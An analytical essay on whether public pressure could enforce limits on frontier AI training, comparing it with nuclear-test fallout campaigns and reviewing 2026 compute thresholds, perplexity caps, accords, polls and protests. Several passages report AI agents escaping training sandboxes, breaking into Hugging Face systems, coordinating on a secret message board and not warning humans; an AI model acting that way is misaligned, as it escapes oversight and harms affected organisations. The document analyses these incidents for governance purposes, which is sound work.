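The comparison with nuclear testing is probably weakest on public attention. Customers may not notice even a halt in training. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training and testing. It was the second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported the first in August, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made afterwards proved insufficient.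 The September pause covered only internal work, and ChatGPT ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed its next big training run from November to January. Outsiders know this because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so in an essay, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If Anthropic had quietly gone ahead, Claude's users would have noticed no difference.

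Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company now publishes some figures, including how it divides its computing power, and plans to let independent evaluators work inside. But evaluators may not be able to pass on what they learn. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its evaluators could freely give their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep the information from helping other developers.

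Japanese scientists got round American secrecy about Castle Bravo by analysing the ash themselves. METR's readers have no sample of their own to check.

### A limit that has to keep moving

People can enforce a rule only if they know what it is, and a limit on AI training would be hard to remember because it would need frequent revision.

Supporters of compute thresholds like them partly because anyone can understand the idea of counting operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that a limit on operations is objective and lets governments step in before a dangerous model exists. Compute also used to be a fairly good measure of a model's ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers needed ever more chips and energy to make better models, so regulators could follow progress by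 tracking those resources.

The number of operations used to train a model is now a worse guide to what it can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These include some of the most capable models of their time. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, so the amount of computation alone doesn't show what a model can do.

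Al Ramiah and colleagues expected this problem and suggested that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to get the same ability, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to stop the same models. Campaigners would have to teach people a new number each time. By contrast, the 150-kiloton limit that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1974 allowed the same size of explosion every year.

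Anthropic has already lowered the training compute threshold it recommends. It called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation of the change in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A lower threshold also covers runs that are harder to see. Using the same chips and 40 per cent use as before:

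| Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days | 100 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 100,000 | 3 days | 100 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 29 days | 10 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 5,000 | 58 days | 5 megawatts |

A training run of 10^25 operations spread over a month is at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, and a slower run falls below that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold drops, finding hidden data centres is the first part of enforcement to fail.

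Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, particularly since the figure covers all stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may still have needed more than 10^26. He guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January needs about 1.5 × 10^27, which would take 100,000 of the example's chips more than a year. If he is right, the largest runs will remain easy to spot for some time, but developers could match slightly older models at much smaller sites.

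An operation isn't a fixed amount of work either. Chips calculate faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Nesov puts the usual gain at about twofold, but at 4.4-fold for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A rule that counted operations would have to specify their precision, and few people would campaign on such a technical detail.

The 10^26 threshold may also miss the events that upset people. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into some systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left that incident outside regulation. A developer could therefore cause a public scandal while staying within the limit, and a breach might cause no trouble that people could see.

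### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI has proposed limiting a model's ability instead of the computation behind it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. The first is that AI companies should agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with limits that can rise over time. The second is that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

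They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to the piece that actually comes next, and 1/8 to the one after that. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been picking at random from four options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid a model from scoring below a certain number.

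Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for this measure eight days earlier. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's scores even though this helped competitors. One clear advantage of perplexity over counting operations is that a company can't get under the limit by making its training more efficient.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman offered it as a starting point, but people can't punish a company for exceeding a limit that hasn't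 been set.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss would make a poor limit on its own. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well, which can greatly improve its abilities without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

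| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to train models below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

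Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Governments similarly shifted to underground tests after 1963.

The scores are also hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own text and in its own units, so 0.90 at OpenAI and 0.90 at Anthropic mean different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is useful for following one company's models over time, but notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost alike despite nearly three years of progress. A newspaper that relied on perplexity would have reported little change over that period.

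Kaplan would rather combine a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the companies would check the results. This would probably be a better guide to danger, but the public would be even less able to check it.

Strontium units were arguably no easier to understand than perplexity, yet parents followed the figures for milk because scientists explained why they mattered. A complicated measure can hold public attention if people trust whoever reports it. But scientists in several cities could test milk for themselves, while normally only the developer can measure the perplexity of a model it keeps on its own computers.

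A limit can also be simple to state but hard to check. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anyone can understand that promise, but only Anthropic knows when the 14 days began. The public could more easily police a promise to admit auditors and let them report freely, since an auditor could announce that a company had turned it away.

### Later harm, loyal customers and China

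Sceptics can add that any harm from a training run comes later, when people use the model. Fallout was also slow to cause cancer, and invisible, but parents protested because they could read how much strontium-90 was in the milk. AI has no common measure of exposure that would let people worry about a particular run before it had done any damage.

The claim that harm comes only through use is also wrong in at least one case, because the agents that got into Hugging Face's systems were in training and evaluation, as 吴 (2026) reported in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. However, the public may learn of such accidents only when a company admits them, whereas the crew of the Lucky Dragon came home visibly ill. Anthropic found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and 北京商报 reports that two affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

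More than a billion people now use AI products, and many rely on them at work. People could oppose nuclear tests without giving up anything they enjoyed, but a strict limit on training would delay better versions of a product they like, so they might side with the company. However, people can like a product and still object to a danger in it, as milk drinkers did with fallout. OpenAI's September pause also left ChatGPT running, so its users had little reason to complain. Customers are unlikely to oppose a limit they don't notice, though few may defend it.

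Rivalry with China gives companies and politicians a ready excuse for going ahead. After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted to stop American progress did so "because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An American company that broke a limit could say it was serving the country.

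Nuclear tests also had patriotic defenders, but most Americans in the 1950s would have accepted a halt that included the Soviet Union. Rivalry is therefore a better excuse for refusing a unilateral halt than for refusing a joint one. Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping that same week to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

A joint limit on AI training would be hard to check. The 1963 treaty required no inspectors, but to enforce a limit on training, countries would probably need to put power meters or inspectors inside each other's data centres, or track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Chips already sold are harder to find.

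People would mostly learn of a breach of AI training limits from a rival government, and might not believe it. People in different countries disagreed about who was to blame for the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, although nobody disputed that the tests had happened. If the only evidence were a disputed meter reading from a data centre, people would find it even easier to believe their own side.

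## The case that AI training could become a public cause

Those who think AI training could become a public cause argue that people can be made to care about an invisible danger, as they were with fallout. Fallout was invisible, like any danger from AI training, and for almost nine years after the first nuclear explosion few people outside the test programmes worried about it. Public concern grew with a trigger event (the Castle Bravo test, which made fishermen sick), experts whom the public believed (Pauling and the geneticists, who explained the risk), and a measurement that ordinary people could follow (the amount of strontium-90 in milk, which parents could read about).

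On this account, the sceptics' description of AI would have fitted fallout fairly well in 1953. The parallel isn't exact, because anyone with a radiation meter could have measured fallout that year if they had thought to. But the optimists only need AI to acquire rough equivalents of the three things, which it started to do in the autumn of 2026.

### Would the blame reach the training run?

The closest AI equivalent to the Bravo test so far is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls it a warning shot and reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. The story is strange enough to hold people's attention. But the agents hurt nobody, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the economic damage as minimal. Amodei is more worried about a later swarm of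 agents, which he thinks might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A predicted harm is harder to campaign on than an injury that has already happened, since Japanese shoppers gave up tuna because contaminated fish were already in the market.

A trigger event doesn't have to be a disaster, though. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has studied protests against technology, gives the example of genetically modified crops in Europe. Public opinion turned against them between 1996 and 1999, although they had caused no clear large-scale harm. He partly attributes this to two unrelated events, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease. Campaigners could use these events because they had been organising since the 1980s. A scandal only loosely related to training could also turn the public against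 AI, provided that a movement already exists.

In one way, the break-in supports the case that AI training could become a public cause, because the developer's own models did the damage without a customer's involvement. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the models were in internal testing, and OpenAI found that unintended communication among its agents had risen sharply during training.

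Blame would spread more widely if the model were already on sale. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to manage appointments, and the agent deletes 10,000 patient records. The patients blame the hospital, the hospital blames the software firm that set the agent up, and the firm replies that hospital staff gave the agent permission to delete files. If investigators reach the company that trained the model, they will probably ask why the safeguards failed. To blame the training run, someone would have to show that the model learned the behaviour during it and that a slower or smaller run would have avoided this.

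METR wants investigations that could establish at least the first of these. According to The Decoder, it proposed that AI companies log incidents and investigate the worst ones to find out what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or review it. Rotblat did something similar when he worked out part of the Bravo bomb's design from its ash. He could do this without American permission, but METR needs the company's logs.

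Even if people blame the training run, they may settle for a more secure sandbox instead of a limit on training, much as most American protesters settled for underground tests. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, each new escape will strengthen the argument for slowing down, but campaigners will probably lose their best examples if containment works.

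### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said that their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

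Coxon worked on pretraining, so he knew about training runs firsthand. Five days later he appeared on national television, and ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described him as a former safety researcher. The error is small, but it suggests how easily news coverage could leave out the training run itself.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The fallout campaigners had no insider like this. Thomas Murray of the AEC favoured a moratorium on large tests, but he made the case to the president, and nobody running the tests said publicly that testing might kill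 everyone. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that outsiders cannot check.

The companies' leaders joined in on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed slower development within nine hours. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point* for *Time*, wrote that Coxon's resignation had put AI safety "in the spotlight".

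Amodei's proposal was milder than it sounded. He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026). A campaign with a simple demand, such as an end to training above a certain size, can quote his warnings, but his conclusions don't support that demand.

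Amodei also has an interest in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thinks this is a reason not to leave such men in charge. The objection doesn't apply so easily to Coxon, who gave up his place in the industry.

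Employees can pressure AI companies by choosing where to work, as well as by issuing warnings. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this is informal enforcement by job applicants, and it could work faster than a consumer boycott because companies compete hard for researchers. But he is describing his own company's success, and applicants can only reward practices they know about.

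### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

The researchers disputed this, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive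 details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

From this evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets from its rivals, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Strauss got into trouble in 1954 because reporters could disprove his specific claims about the fishermen, whereas OpenAI's explanation is too general to disprove.

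The dismissals could help or hurt informal enforcement. They gave the press three named people with a grievance, which tends to make a story easier to follow. But the researchers fear that how OpenAI communicated about their departure has discouraged remaining staff from disagreeing openly. If staff become more guarded with evaluators, the public will lose one of its few sources of information about training.

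### What governments did next

President Trump at first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Then, on 26 September, Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some involved government websites, and the report prompted new calls for government action, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026).

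Three days later Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", so companies that broke it would be judged by the public rather than a court.

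*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to the run of safety failures. The timing supports this, but the administration also chose the response that suited it best. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators more than two weeks earlier, so that part of the accord required nothing new of it.

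Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. It has since gained deadlines. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord easier to enforce informally, because a reporter can call each company on 1 January and ask who its auditor is.

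On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from his office, sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and disclosure of risks and incidents. But Burnham indicated that a dedicated British law should wait for international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States and China also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

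Governments therefore responded within weeks, much faster than they moved towards a test ban after Bravo. But none of these measures limits a training run. Investors didn't obviously punish any AI company either. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

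### Looking for an equivalent of the strontium unit

A public website called *The Hugging Face Incident* uses a few numbers to explain the July break-in. About 1,200 agents broke out and began to coordinate. About 700 took part in the attack, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, three considered warning humans, and none did. These numbers are easy to remember and repeat. But they describe a single event, whereas officials measured strontium-90 in milk repeatedly, so parents could see whether contamination was rising or falling.

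The "tens of thousands" of incidents in Mills's report could start such a series, but the figure means little unless people know how much work the agents did. If there were 30,000 incidents, that would be one per 100,000 tasks if the agents did three billion tasks, but one per 100 if they did three million. People would also need to know how many incidents were serious. Anthropic's finding of three escapes in about 141,000 test runs, or roughly one in 47,000, is closer to a useful measurement because it includes the number of runs, although Anthropic did the counting itself.

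New laws could make AI companies keep reporting safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carries a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. A fine that small probably won't deter anyone, so the law will depend a good deal on companies' fear of bad publicity.

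However, a report to a state office doesn't automatically reach the public. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to produce a yearly summary from 2027, with the incidents anonymised and combined. People would be able to see whether the total was rising but not which company to blame, so they couldn't organise a boycott. SB 53 also defines frontier models by the 10^26-operation threshold, so incidents involving models trained with less computation might not be counted.

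Incident counts could also lead the public to blame the wrong company, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. Suppose two companies each have 100 escapes in a year, and one detects 80 of them while the other detects 20. A newspaper comparing those counts would report that the more careful company was four times as dangerous. Measurements of fallout in milk avoided this problem because officials could use the same method in every city. Outside evaluators working in all the companies could apply one definition of an incident and look equally hard everywhere, which is a good reason to have them even if they have no power to stop a training run.

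The laws' main advantage is that they make reporting harder to stop. Japan's government could end the tuna scare by stopping its tests of the fish, but a company that is legally required to report can't end a scare so easily, at least not openly.

### How often has protest worked?

If AI training does become a public cause, campaigners will want to know how much they can expect to achieve. Harrison tried to estimate this from earlier technologies. He looked for cases that resembled AI in what drove the technology forward, such as company profits or rivalry between states, and in why people wanted to restrain it. For each case he estimated the probability of the outcome with protests and subtracted the probability without them. The results are in percentage points:

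| Outcome | Effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels a test of reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | 30–60 |
| British researchers cancel a similar experiment | 10–30 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Countries ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| International rules on CFCs become stricter, from 1990 | 1–10 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
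| Nuclear arms treaties follow | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| European countries stop approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Britain adopts stronger climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |

The pattern is plausible. Protest did well against a university, which put its experiment on hold within weeks of an open letter from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous organisation. But the estimates are mostly low for nuclear weapons and international agreements, the closest comparisons for a treaty limiting AI training.

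The numbers deserve little weight. Harrison acknowledges that he spent only a few hours on each case and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He also first calculated the effect of protests by subtracting the probability of the outcome without them from 100 per cent. A reader pointed out that this treats the protests as having made the outcome certain. If a ban had a 40 per cent chance without protests and a 55 per cent chance with them, the first formula would put their effect at 60 percentage points instead of 15. Harrison corrected the definition, but both probabilities are still guesses, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests.

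His choice of cases is a bigger problem. He picked ones in which some restraint followed, so they can show that protest sometimes helps, but not how often it fails. Including either the American refusal of a moratorium in 1954 or the French tests of 1995–96 would have lowered the average. The estimates are also almost entirely about getting a decision made, so they are little evidence of whether the public could deter or punish a company that later broke a limit.

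Another critic objected that none of these movements had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that protesters had beaten rich opponents before. He cited biotechnology companies, which spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and German energy companies, which stood to earn about €73 billion more if their reactors ran longer. The German example is good, but the biotechnology one partly supports his critic, because the lobbying was in the United States, where farmers now grow more than 70 million hectares of modified crops, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe.

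### A pause that nobody lifts

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that strong public pressure for a limit is also a risk, because people might impose a pause on AI and never end it. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably be harmful. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

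Barnett describes three ways a government could halt advanced AI. It could ban the technology outright, as many governments have banned human cloning. It could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month halt to nuclear power became part of a permanent phase-out. Or it could set safety rules so strict that nobody can meet them.

He expects a pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many people fear that a model will hide its intentions, and a good test result can't fully rule that out. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI abilities could jump suddenly as soon as it ended. A longer pause would lead to a bigger jump, which would make ending the pause seem more frightening.

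Barnett cites the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium as one that later became an indefinite ban. The example doesn't fit very well, because the moratorium collapsed in 1961 and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. The American law of 1992 supports his point better, since the suspension it imposed was meant to last nine months and was still in effect 34 years later.

An indefinite pause could mean losing whatever AI would have contributed, including cures for diseases. It would also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall about 10,000-fold in ten years (2^13.3), so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000. A government would then have to monitor small firms and perhaps individuals. Barnett thinks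 maintaining a pause for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

Barnett's critics made two main replies. One was that people would give up the pause long before they accepted a police state, so pushing for a pause adds very little to that danger. Barnett answered that this would make the pause infeasible rather than dangerous, which is still a reason to think less of it. But his answer works only against an indefinite pause. Campaigners might instead get a shorter pause or better safety rules, and his critics expected most of the benefit to come from these outcomes.

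The second reply was that a pause need not stop all research. Governments could ban dangerous systems while letting scientists study safer ones, then allow each system once there was evidence that it was safe. Barnett said he would be happy with rules that blocked only dangerous AI, if anyone knew how to write them. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how long it would take to learn to tell safe systems from dangerous ones, and whether the public would accept the evidence.

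Public pressure makes that last step harder. A movement grows by convincing people that something is dangerous, and it has little reason to tell them when the danger has passed. It would help if the limit included an end date or clear conditions for restarting, but the 1992 law set an end date and allowed more tests, and testing still didn't resume. Companies will have noticed such precedents, and a company that expects a six-month pause to last ten years has much more reason to fight it or break it early.

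## What polls, protests and votes on AI show so far

Campaigners have so far struggled to get enough people to act on AI, whereas Barnett worried that the public would never let a government end a pause. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but hardly any named technology as the country's main problem in the first half of 2026, and protests against AI have been small. The strongest pressure has come from people who vote to keep data centres out of their towns, mostly because of concerns about water, electricity and quality of life.

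Sceptics and optimists disagree about whether worry over AI will change how people vote, buy and protest, and whether the public will direct that worry at training. The first question is still open because much of the evidence predates the warnings of September 2026. The evidence on the second favours the sceptics.

### Too fast for most people

AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation and as OpenAI was pausing its training for the second time. In the poll, 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

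Majorities of both parties, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, said AI was advancing too fast. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. This agreement is a better starting point than opponents of nuclear testing had in 2025, when opinion of Trump's nuclear policy split sharply by party.

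But people could rate as many priorities as highly as they liked. The parties also gave similar ratings to promoting technological innovation, and a strict limit on training might force a choice between innovation and control. It's also unclear what people meant by "too quickly". Someone afraid of losing a job to AI and someone afraid of extinction would give the same answer, though a law against replacing staff might satisfy the first.

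AP-NORC's summary includes no question about halting training. A 2023 British poll came closer to asking about that. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reports that 60 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 per cent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. YouGov ran the poll with Control AI, a group that campaigns for such restrictions. The newsletter doesn't give the wording, which matters when a campaign group is paying for the questions, and the poll is three years old.

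The word "global" may also account for much of the support. In 1955 far more Americans favoured a joint halt to hydrogen bomb tests than a unilateral one. To find out whether Americans would support a limit on AI training, a pollster would have to ask at least two questions: should American companies stop training models above a certain size if Chinese companies also stop, and should they stop if Chinese companies carry on? If the answers differed as much as they did in 1955, an American company that broke a purely national limit could expect plenty of public sympathy.

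### What people name without being asked

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. It doesn't offer a list of answers, so a response of "AI" would show that the person was already thinking about it.

Few people named technology as a top problem in Gallup's polls up to the summer of 2026. When Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults in May, 26 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 15 per cent the cost of living, 13 per cent the economy in general and 8 per cent immigration. Less than half of one per cent, or about five people at most, named the advance of computers and technology, even though respondents could name more than one problem. That share had not risen above 1 per cent since at least November 2025, and it was below half a per cent again in July (Gallup, 2026).

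Gallup has no separate category for AI, which could hide some concern. An answer about AI taking jobs might have gone under unemployment, which got 1 per cent in May. Another 4 per cent gave non-economic answers that fitted no category. Even if all of these answers had been about AI, which is very unlikely, the total would have been only about 6 per cent.

An issue can have influence despite a low score on this question. Nuclear testing did little better in 1959, four years before the test ban treaty. A small minority that cares a great deal can make a difference, especially if the people in charge are already inclined to agree with it. But a score this low is evidence against expecting ordinary voters to notice a breach and punish it.

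Gallup's July interviews ended on the 19th, about seven weeks before Coxon's warning, so they can't show whether the warning changed anything. There are some signs that it did. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people joined the campaign group PauseAI UK within days. Its director, Joseph Miller, said that after three years of steady growth the message had suddenly clicked. But signing up to a campaign takes little effort, and the surge came while the story was getting heavy news coverage. Answers to the open question will be a better guide. If the share of people naming technology reached 5 per cent and stayed there for several months after the coverage faded, that would be much stronger evidence for the optimists than another poll about whether AI is moving too fast.

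Worried voters also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC survey, 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party they trusted more on the issue, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Voters who think both parties would handle AI equally badly will probably choose between them on other issues. This could change quickly, since an ambitious candidate could take up an issue on which neither party has a clear lead.

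### The marches

Protest takes more effort than answering a pollster, and very few people have protested over AI. Miller told Foot that only he and one other campaigner attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. A PauseAI press release (2026) says a march in London in February 2026 was the largest ever held specifically about AI. In San Francisco, where several of the main companies are based, protesters gathered outside a technology conference (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026) and outside OpenAI (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports on the two most recent protests.

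| Protest in 2026 | Turnout | Main demand | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | more than 300 | AI company chiefs should publicly back a pause in frontier development | PauseAI |
| San Francisco, 17 September | about two dozen | stop the AI race | Torrez |
| San Francisco, 20 October | about two dozen | freeze AI development until the public and Congress set rules | KQED |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November | around 1,000 | a moratorium on advanced AI until it is verifiably safe and under democratic control | Mills |
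| London, 5 December | hundreds | state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres | Mills |

The October gathering was part of a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. If two dozen people had turned up in each city, the national total would have been about 1,200. Some places probably drew more, but San Francisco should have been one of the easier places to draw a crowd. Marches across France on a single day in September 1995 drew at least 60,000 people, and France kept testing nuclear weapons.

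Optimists can point to rising attendance at protests. If the London march in February and the PauseAI rally in November are comparable, attendance more than tripled in under nine months, doubling about every five months. *One year of PauseAI UK* sets out a hopeful scenario in which protests double every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause.

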